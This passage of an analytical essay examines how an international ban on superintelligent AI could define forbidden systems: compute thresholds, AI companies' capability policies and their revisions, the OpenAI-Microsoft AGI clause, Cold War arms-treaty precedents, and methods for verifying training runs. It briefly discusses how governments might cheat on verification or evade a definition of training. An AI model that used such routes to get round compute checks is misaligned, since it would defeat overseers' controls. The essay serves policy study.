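| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The early evidence for the lower threshold roughly fits this. Steady growth from 30 models to 165 would have put the total near 48 in April 2026, when Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. If those were all new models, the count was somewhat ahead of the median forecast.

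The forecast for 10^26 looks weaker. It assumes that developers will keep putting most of their training compute into runs close to the largest size, and Anthropic's disclosure casts doubt on that. Counts of models above 10^26 also depend on outsiders' guesses, which have already proved unreliable. Even a low count could mean that developers no longer need so much compute, so it would not be reassuring.

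Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the industry, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a manageable workload for an evaluation unit with 36 staff. Under the median forecast for the fixed threshold, the same unit would have more than four models per employee, though some would never enter the European market. A moving threshold would not work for a ban, however, because each record-breaking run would raise the limit for everyone.

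### Capability thresholds at the AI companies

Companies adopted capability thresholds voluntarily. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched safeguards to levels of model capability and committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months.

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed this threshold, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule that out. These included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the model. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July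 2025, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic (2026) concluded that preset levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" when it rewrote its policy in February. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

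Anthropic also says that it could introduce those safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, and it went on selling the model. A company that responds to doubt by improving its filters may not be willing to delete a model for the same reason. The safeguards for Anthropic's higher levels would have been much more expensive. The company cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible", and in the February rewrite it gave up fixed safeguards for each future level.

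Anthropic also gave up its unconditional promise to stop, a change Williams and Freund discuss in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead over its competitors or strong evidence that all of them have strong safeguards. Otherwise it recommends measures for the whole industry and says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. A personal defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments, including in this situation.

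A treaty would remove much of that reason because it would also bind the competitors, so the retreat is weaker evidence against a treaty than it first seems. But the retreat does suggest that a government would loosen a limit once it believed a rival was ignoring it.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic publishes a log of its revisions, which makes it possible to follow its thresholds over three years:

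- In October 2024 the company downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and acquire resources on their own. Reaching it would now prompt more testing instead of stricter safeguards, because Anthropic no longer thought that these abilities required them.
- The same revision removed several numbers. Testers had to spend 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation and leave a sixfold margin before the next level. Afterwards they had to match the effort of a likely attacker and estimate informally how much a model might improve.
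- In March 2025 the threshold for advanced weapons work covered models that could substantially help a moderately funded state programme. By July 2026 it covered models that could replace scarce experts, of whom there might be a few hundred in the world.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some are good. Fixed tests go out of date, and a company that learns more about a danger should describe it better. But nearly all of these revisions replaced something an outsider could check with something that needs judgement. For example, a rival government could check whether testers spent 1% of the compute more easily than whether they tried as hard as a terrorist would.

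OpenAI has also changed its framework. The first version, in December 2023, had four levels of risk in four areas, including persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion from the framework to other policies and kept only the top two levels. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies had similar evidence and made opposite decisions, so negotiators could not assume that experts will agree even on which abilities a treaty should list.

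A ban could borrow the warning levels that Google DeepMind's framework sets below its "Critical Capability Levels". In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the warning level for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical level. Reaching a warning level prompts more frequent tests while there is still time to prepare. Google DeepMind runs these tests on its own models, so the framework doesn't show what a rival would accept.

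Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a laboratory to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way, and to act if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. This discretion is sensible for a company managing its own risks, but it would undermine a ban between rival states because each government would decide which of its own violations were harmless.

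### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

The threshold closest to a proposed ban concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic added it to its policy in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, and reworded it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026 and again in April and July. According to Anthropic's log, the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". Legislators drafting Representative Casar's narrower bill would face the same difficulty.

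A model can now meet it in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Or the pace of progress could double, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change and even faster progress likely to follow. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. If developers normally gain 3-fold a year from more compute and 3-fold from better algorithms, their effective scale grows by

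3 × 3 = 9 times a year

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' growth into one. If growth is normally 9 times a year, that means growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. This takes much more than doubling researchers' output, because twice the work does not usually bring twice the progress.

In the July revision, Anthropic settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut growth to 3-fold a year, and AI brought it back to 9-fold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, since 9-fold growth equals two years of 3-fold growth, but the overall pace would be no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because there would be a good argument that progress was continuing at the same rate. That reasoning is defensible for a company worried about runaway acceleration, but under a ban with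 the same rule, AI could legally take over a great deal of research as long as something else slowed progress.

*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the outside organisation METR, found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In August Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the private version, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking that the models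 had not crossed the threshold.

METR's later estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3, so an estimate of 1.97 cannot establish whether the limit of 2 was crossed. METR could also publish only part of its case because of Anthropic's redactions, and it had no power to overrule the company.

On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, adding that this was uncertain. The next day, it told investors in a revised filing for its stock market listing that the company had met it. The two statements are compatible because the filing relied on what Anthropic expected from future models and on the company's overall rate of progress. The policy allows this, since it applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

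Counting expectations helps because evidence of faster progress arrives after the research that caused it. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But nobody outside the company can check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

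Anthropic did not have to stop anything when it made its determination. Its policy calls for detailed logs of AI development, ambitious security research and more testing of its models. The company said it was still evaluating the implications. If the same sentence in the policy had been a ban, it would have ended the company's main business nine days before its shares began trading, and it is hard to believe the company would have used the word "expect".

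### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

At least one important contract has given a verbal definition legal force, though it governed commercial rights rather than safety. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it gained commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the history of this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A court would have had trouble deciding what "highly", "most" and "economically valuable" meant.

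In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a different test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is more precise, but it measures earning power rather than danger, so it could count an AI that writes advertisements and might miss one that could overthrow a government. It also left room for dispute, because the systems only had to be able to make the profit, and accountants can't audit profits that haven't been earned.

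OpenAI stood to gain if AGI arrived early, because Microsoft's rights would then end, and Microsoft stood to gain if it arrived late. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not say who would choose the experts or what evidence they would need. A treaty would need such a panel at least as much, because each government would want to deny that its own system was superintelligent and claim that its rival's was.

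The experts never got to show whether they could do the job. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. In April they agreed that OpenAI would pay Microsoft until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" in OpenAI's words, and that Microsoft would have a licence until 2032. Willison concluded that the clause was dead. The companies had replaced a definition with dates, which anyone can check. A treaty could use dates for reviews or for the end of a pause, but not to identify a forbidden system.

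The same partnership also contained the closest thing to a ban in this record. Until October 2025, Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) confirms, and could not train models above a certain amount of compute. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, as saying that "for a company of our scale, that's a big limitation". The article describes the cap as measured in calculations per second. A contract or treaty that mistakenly capped speed instead of total calculations would let a developer train a model of any size by running slowly for longer.

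Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their test for AGI twice, but they are not known to have argued about what the compute cap meant. Suleyman's complaint suggests that the cap did restrain Microsoft. How OpenAI would have detected a violation is not public, and a business partner that can be sued for breach of contract is easier to hold to an agreement than a rival state.

The cap ended with the October 2025 deal, in which Microsoft supported OpenAI's conversion into a new kind of company and in exchange gained the freedom to pursue AGI. A compute threshold remained only for models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology before AGI, and the companies set it "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the day. The governments that control a treaty's limit could likewise trade it away for something else they want from each other, such as lower tariffs or a territorial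 settlement.

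## How arms treaties defined what they banned

A court could have enforced Microsoft's compute cap because it was part of a contract. Governments that distrust one another rarely have a court they would all obey. Such governments still agreed to limit weapons during and after the Cold War, then argued for years about what the limits covered. Four of their treaties set limits in different ways: with a number, a description of a technology, a purpose, and an undefined word. Each approach has a counterpart among the proposals for an AI ban.

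### A number: 150 kilotons

The closest precedent for a compute cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Timerbaev (2007), a Soviet negotiator, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the delegations finished the text in about three weeks and printed it on treaty paper with the yield limit left blank.

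Accounts differ on how the leaders filled the blank. Timerbaev heard from a former White House official that Henry Kissinger talked the American side down from 600 kilotons to 200, and then to 150. In *The Politics of Verification* (1993), van der Vink and Paine write that Nixon proposed 100 and Kissinger raised it to 150 overnight because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Neither account describes anyone working out the yield at which a test becomes dangerous. Van der Vink and Paine think the leaders probably chose 150 because it barely affected the American weapons programme. Miotti and Wasil's draft AI treaty also leaves its cap blank, and the 1974 talks suggest that leaders who want a deal can fill such a gap quickly, with a number that restricts neither of them much.

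The limit took effect only in March 1976. Until then both sides were free to test prototypes, and the American ones had yields two to seven times the limit. A compute cap with a delayed start would encourage the same rush. The result could be worse, because a laboratory that finished training a model above the cap before the deadline could keep running and copying it.

The main dispute was about measurement. An underground explosion shakes the ground, and analysts in another country work back from the size of the seismic waves to the yield:

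magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

American experts put the uncertainty at a "factor of 2". For an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. If the errors are purely random, the chances work out as follows:

| Actual yield | Chance that the estimate is 150 or less | Chance that the estimate is above 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons (legal) | 50% | 2.5% |
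| 200 kilotons | 21% | 13% |
| 300 kilotons | 2.5% | 50% |

Half of all tests exactly at the limit would produce estimates above it, so a single estimate of 170 kilotons does not prove a violation. Repeated cheating would still probably be detected, because a country that tested four times at 200 kilotons would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of getting four estimates within the limit.

Random errors cancel out over many tests, but an error in the site correction shifts every estimate in the same direction. The US had based its formula mainly on explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The cold rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan passes it on, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same yield. American experts had known of the problem since the 1960s. When they exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada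 formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. With an error that large, any test above 40 kilotons would look illegal.

In 1977 a panel of US government scientists agreed that estimates of the size of Soviet tests should be lowered, but to avoid missing a violation it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. Some estimates therefore stayed above the limit, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The evidence favours Soviet compliance. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to break the limit, and van der Vink and Paine report that with the best correction every Soviet result fell within the scatter expected from legal tests. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* took the opposite view, that even the 1977 correction was a way of explaining violations away.

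Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had sent seismologists to the Soviet Union. Both men accuse officials of exaggerating the uncertainty to put off a complete test ban, and the testimony they quote supports them. In 1988 the head of the US arms control agency told Congress that the US could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling violations likely. He treated a weakness in the American measurements as evidence against the Soviet Union. Officials could do the same under an AI treaty if inspectors had to guess how efficiently a rival's chips ran, because a wrong guess would raise or lower every estimate for that country.

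As a remedy, the treaty required each side to give the other the true yields of two past explosions for each distinct testing area, so that analysts could adjust their formulas. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and several US senators would not ratify because they doubted the estimates. The two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988. Negotiators of a compute cap could avoid this deadlock by having each side disclose the true totals of a few past training runs before ratification.

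The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields on site, with a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. In a joint experiment in August 1988, Soviet scientists watched the Americans use this method on a US test in Nevada. The cable measurement gave 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. Soviet seismic monitoring, a method Washington had called inadequate, gave 140. The State Department declared that the test conformed to the treaty, and the Soviet news agency TASS ran a headline about an American "violation".

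New protocols agreed in June 1990 let the treaty enter into force that December, sixteen years after its signing. According to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, they provided for on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection above 35. Checks therefore began at about a quarter of the legal limit. MIRI's draft similarly starts monitoring training runs at a hundredth of its cap. The two sides had also agreed in the 1970s that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. A compute cap needs a similar allowance, since a run can overshoot its planned total. Because a model that overshot would still exist, unlike an exploded bomb, the rule would also have to specify what happens to it.

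The 1974 limit did not cover explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals or creating gas storage. The Soviet Union carried out 124 of these. Timerbaev explains that nobody can tell a peaceful nuclear explosion from a military one, so a country could have tested weapons and called the tests peaceful. After another year and a half of talks, the negotiators applied the same 150-kiloton limit to peaceful explosions. MIRI's draft would let officials authorise special training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes, and the Soviet-American experience suggests giving those runs a numerical limit as well.

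In some ways a FLOP total is easier to establish than a yield, because it can be confirmed from a developer's records and chips. However, it measures only the computation that went into a model, whereas a yield in kilotons measures the explosion. AI capability has no settled physical unit, and a model's score in hours on METR's tests depends on which tasks the testers chose. Even the kiloton limit became somewhat less effective over fourteen years, as missiles became more accurate and weapons designers learned to extrapolate from smaller tests. At the recent pace of algorithmic progress, a FLOP cap would become less effective much faster.

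### A described technology: missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, because each side feared that the other might strike first if it could block retaliation. Its drafters had to describe a technology that was still changing. Article II defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V bans developing, testing or deploying ABM systems that are based at sea, in the air or in space, or are mobile on land.

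The negotiators foresaw lasers and other new devices and dealt with them in a side document, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Under its Statement D, specific limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles" would be subject to discussion and agreement between the two governments. The statement does not specify whether a country could develop and test such a system before they had agreed.

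That became important after March 1983, when President Reagan announced a programme to defend the US against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed the US to develop and test systems based on new principles, and restricted only their deployment. People called this the "broad" interpretation because it gave governments broader rights. US administrations had held the "narrow" interpretation, which banned more, for thirteen years.

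Supporters of the broad reading made a serious argument in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a text in the Congressional Record, that Statement D would be superfluous if the treaty's articles already covered future technology. Defenders of the narrow reading answered that the word "currently" shows the list of components only describes the technology of 1972, and that Statement D makes sense as a rule for fixed, land-based systems, the only kind that Article V does not ban.

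The next day Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the treaty, called the question legally ambiguous in his *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, addressed to McFarlane. He wrote that the negotiating record showed that in 1972 the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems and the Soviets had resisted. By 1985 the two governments had swapped positions, and the chief of the Soviet general staff was calling the new American reading a "deliberate deceit". Each had favoured loose wording when it suited its own plans. A government that trails in AI today might likewise insist on a strict definition and regret it after catching up.

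Nitze also warned that the new way of reading could backfire. The US was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. Another agreed statement allowed radars of that size for tracking objects in space, so the American case depended on reading that exception in light of the whole treaty. If Washington read Statement D in isolation, Moscow could do the same with the statement on radars. Rival governments therefore have some reason not to reinterpret an ambiguous text, at least while each has a complaint it wants to keep making.

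Days later Reagan settled on a compromise. The White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), a presidential directive, calls the broader interpretation "fully justified" but keeps the research programme within the stricter one. The stricter reading affected the research. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complaining that the programme's structure was already hurting it, and that an experiment meant to intercept its target had been "redesigned to miss".

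The Senate did most to defeat the new interpretation. *The Treaty Power*, by Joe Biden, then a senator, and John Ritch, who worked for the Foreign Relations Committee, gives the opponents' account. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had claimed that testimony to the Senate in 1972 supported the broad reading, but he later withdrew the claim and blamed the research of young lawyers on his staff. Congress then blocked any missile defence tests that only the broad reading would allow. When the Senate approved a different arms treaty in 1988, it attached a condition that presidents must interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had understood it at the time. In 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty, under which the treaty covered new systems "without regard to the technology utilized" (Malamud, 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to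 "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*).

The ABM Treaty allowed defences against shorter-range missiles but left unclear how capable they could become before they counted as ABM systems. Negotiators later agreed on numerical limits. Systems with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second would be exempt, provided that nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. For faster interceptors, each country would still decide for itself whether its system complied. These agreements never took effect, and the US left the treaty in 2002.

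An AI ban that describes today's methods would face the same problem as the ABM Treaty. If it defined training as adjusting a model's parameters, a developer could leave the parameters alone, make the system more capable by letting it build up a large store of its own notes and programs, and argue that no training had taken place. The drafters would do better to state a default for unforeseen methods, such as a ban on developing them until the parties agree on limits. Statement D called for discussion and agreement on limits, but did not say whether development could go ahead in the meantime.

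The American argument lasted eight years, and the treaty survived it partly because space weapons were still far from ready. A new AI training method could be in use within weeks. Space weapons also need rockets and test ranges that satellites can watch, whereas a new training method produces a file that its owner can copy. The Senate restrained the White House through its control of money and its record of what officials had promised. The treaty gave Moscow no way to do so, and an AI treaty can't assume that every party has an independent legislature.

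### A purpose: chemical weapons

Industry needs many dangerous chemicals, so negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, could not simply ban them. Their definition of a chemical weapon covers all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, except those intended for permitted purposes such as industry, medicine and research, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The last condition means inspectors can check the types and quantities of chemicals instead of having to judge a government's intentions. Nitrogen mustard, for example, is both a chemical weapon and a cancer drug. A hospital pharmacy could plausibly hold a few grams for treating patients, but medical use would not explain a tonne in an army depot.

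The convention also has three lists of named chemicals, called schedules, which mostly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors visit. The ban covers chemicals outside these lists too. Chlorine is on none of them because cities use it to treat drinking water, but dropping it on people is a clear violation, and international investigators concluded that Syria's air force did so in 2018. The Novichok nerve agents were also unlisted when attackers used one against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury that year, but the general definition already made the weapon illegal. The member states added Novichok agents to the strictest list in 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

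The exceptions in the Chemical Weapons Convention have caused more trouble than its lists of chemicals. The treaty permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic drug, which killed more than a hundred hostages. Governments disagreed for years about whether the exception could cover such drugs. The member states decided only in 2021, by a vote, that spraying them was not consistent with law enforcement.

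The Sanders and Casar bill has a similar structure, with a general definition of superintelligence and a list of six precursor traits. But any one of those traits makes a system illegal, whatever its purpose, while a listed chemical can still be legal depending on who holds it and how much they have. If the traits triggered declarations and inspections instead, a hospital whose drug-discovery model can also deceive people would have to justify the model to officials rather than defend itself before a jury.

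The purpose test works badly for AI. A laboratory can identify the molecule in a flask, but testers often can't tell whether a model has a given ability. Quantity is the best evidence of a chemical's purpose, but it means little for software, because the same file can serve one hospital or be copied for a million users. An owner can also change a model's purpose with a little post-training. More fundamentally, a chemical has no aims, so its owner's intentions largely determine what happens to it, but supporters of an AI ban fear a system that does not do what its makers intend. A company with good intentions could build such a system, and a ban worded by purpose would allow it to.

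### An undefined word: "manufacture"

Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids countries without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. The treaty does not define "manufacture" or "nuclear weapon". It also bans "other nuclear explosive devices", so that a country could not exempt a bomb by claiming it was for peaceful uses such as digging canals.

Before approving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, US senators asked what its ban on the "manufacture" of nuclear weapons covered. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, said he could not give a comprehensive definition but offered some criteria. Evidence that an activity was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, as would making components that could only be relevant to a nuclear explosive. Enriching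 uranium or stockpiling nuclear material for a peaceful programme would not, provided that international inspectors had access.

These criteria leave it unclear whether many activities between owning a reactor and building a bomb are banned. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had run a coordinated set of activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. That looks like a violation under Foster's emphasis on purpose, but not under a literal reading of "manufacture", because Iran had not made anything.

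The treaty has lasted anyway, partly because inspectors do not have to decide what the word means. They count nuclear material, and a dispute about missing material is much easier to settle than one about a government's intentions. The IAEA's unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors must be able to notice if that much goes missing. It is not a legal limit, and a country may own far more under inspection, as Japan does with its tonnes of plutonium.

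"Superintelligence" has the same role in MIRI's draft, whose opening article follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the FLOP limits resemble the significant quantity. The precedent supports using a broad word to state the aim and a number to trigger action. Foster's criteria would be much less useful for AI, because a bomb needs some parts that have hardly any other use, whereas the chips, code and data that might produce a superintelligence also produce ordinary chatbots. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) makes the related point that nuclear energy and nuclear weapons are fairly easy to tell apart, but more powerful AI is directly more dangerous.

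The significant quantity is also an example of how a technical number can go out of date. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and in 1994 the US government disclosed that 4 kilograms is enough for a nuclear explosive. The IAEA still sets the significant quantity at 8 kilograms, partly because some material is lost in making a weapon. Critics have called for a lower figure for decades. Still, a discrepancy of a factor of two is tolerable, and it cannot grow without limit, because too little plutonium cannot sustain a chain reaction. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the compute needed to build a dangerous AI, and better methods may cut the amount by more than half in a single year.

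Counting works for plutonium because anyone who diverts 8 kilograms leaves the store 8 kilograms short. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checks the files will find nothing missing. A limit on how many models a country holds, or where it keeps them, would therefore be much weaker than the nuclear version, whereas a limit on the training run applies before there is anything to copy.

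## What an outside inspector can check

Before an inspector can stop a forbidden training run, they have to detect it, often without seeing the developer's code or trusting what the developer says. How much they can learn depends heavily on how the ban defines a forbidden run.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by researchers at Oxford, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and elsewhere, examines several possible agreements and ways to check them. Its premise is that an agreement may be politically possible only if each state can tell whether the others are complying. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, likewise argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

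### Finding the chips

Large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which someone has to make, ship, house and power. A brief from the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board (United Nations, 2025) lists this reliance on hardware among the reasons compute suits verification. Officials can also measure compute, for instance by operations per second or the number of connected devices, and only a few companies have much of it. The brief adds that control over chips is contested because some countries already restrict their export. A Chinese negotiator might well suspect that an international chip register would help Washington enforce its export controls.

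Scher and colleagues rely on these properties in MIRI's draft agreement, under which the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor what their owners do with them. Tracking new chips is the easiest of these tasks. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so an inspector could count them there and later look for the same serial numbers in registered data centres. Chipmakers and server manufacturers hold this evidence, so the inspector doesn't have to ask the AI developer for it, and it exists before anyone can train a model on the chips.

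Chips that owners already have are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police forces combine supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that another government finds suspicious. Some of this could start without a treaty. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute and that the Commerce Department track sales of American chips.

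The chip count has to be very accurate. Suppose the world has ten million H100-equivalents and the register omits 1% of them. If those 100,000 chips were all in one data centre, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours at 40% of full speed.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to overlook. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, so the site draws about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. It needs a large grid connection and rows of cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph the construction months before the first training run. The US and the Soviet Union checked their arms treaties with satellite photographs from the 1970s onwards. Inspectors can't tell from a photograph whether a building contains AI chips or ordinary servers, though, so someone has to visit. Power and satellite evidence is also useless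 for the smallest clusters in MIRI's draft. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly what three electric cars use while charging at home, so inspectors would depend on the register and on people who come forward to find clusters that small.

### Checking what the chips do

The easiest thing for an inspector to confirm about a data centre is that it is switched off, because an idle one uses little power and gives off little heat. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking anything subtler are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let owners switch them back on.

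That matters a great deal for MIRI's draft, which lets people keep using existing models and permits supervised training below its cap. A general shutdown would be easier to check but much harder for governments to accept, because it would take away the AI services that more than a billion people use.

Inspectors would start by finding out whether chips are running finished models or training new ones. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes inference-only verification, which establishes that chips run only permitted models, from training verification, which establishes that a training run stays within agreed limits, such as a number of FLOP. Training verification is technically harder but allows some training to continue. Lui worries that researchers are putting too much of their effort into inference-only verification. Inference-only checks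 could be enough for a treaty that forbade all training, but a treaty with a FLOP cap would need training verification.

An inspector can check inference by recomputing some of it. The data centre's owner records each request and answer. The inspector later picks a few at random, runs the same requests through the declared model on a machine that both sides trust, and compares the answers. The inspector also has to confirm that the recorded work accounts for all the time the chips were busy, because accurate records could still leave out other work.

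A zero-knowledge proof does a similar job without a second run. It is a mathematical certificate that a computation followed the declared steps, and it reveals nothing about the model's parameters. Researchers have built systems that produce these proofs with little extra computation for a small random sample of a service's answers. Proving a whole frontier training run this way is still a research problem.

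Other methods rely on physical measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports an experiment, published in November, that used the electric current flowing into a chip to check whether the chip was doing the work its owner had declared. The check needs a reference showing what the declared work normally looks like. The researchers tested it with both a complete reference and an incomplete or corrupted one, which is useful because an inspector might have to get the reference from the developer. They also examined how stable the readings are over time and how often the monitor would raise an alarm. The experiment shows that the method can work in a laboratory under some conditions. Using it on a whole data centre that belongs to an unfriendly government would be much harder.

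*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, proposes using devices on the network cables to record the traffic between machines and having inspectors recompute a sample of the work inside an auditing environment that both governments share. This would protect the privacy of AI users and let the inspector check a model without taking a copy home. The system is only a design, and according to the paper, critics will probably find flaws in it before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

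All of these methods will sometimes raise false alarms. If inspectors ran 10,000 checks a day and one in a thousand wrongly flagged a problem, they would have ten false alarms a day. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the same design, warns that a government can cheat with less risk if it can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but that treating every bug as a deliberate violation would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides have to agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more, that ends with a finding of either technical error or bad faith. The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests lasted as long as it did partly because the treaty had no such procedure.

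Inspectors could use factory counts, satellite photographs and site visits now. Recomputation and current sensors have worked in limited trials, but nobody has yet shown that they work together across a large data centre. Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, mentions pilot systems in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* and describes the aim as making claims provable, for example that certain compute only runs inference. The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May, and Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, also wrote of a small group of engineers.

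### Compute allocation disclosures

Developers hold the most precise evidence. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) points out that AI companies know how much compute they used to train their models and could publish the figures immediately. But a rival government would want someone to check the figures.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested a procedure for this in November 2026, which it calls verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes them as regular company reports on how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, which outside auditors verify. His colleagues Larsen and Dean worked out the details for their proposal to limit research compute:

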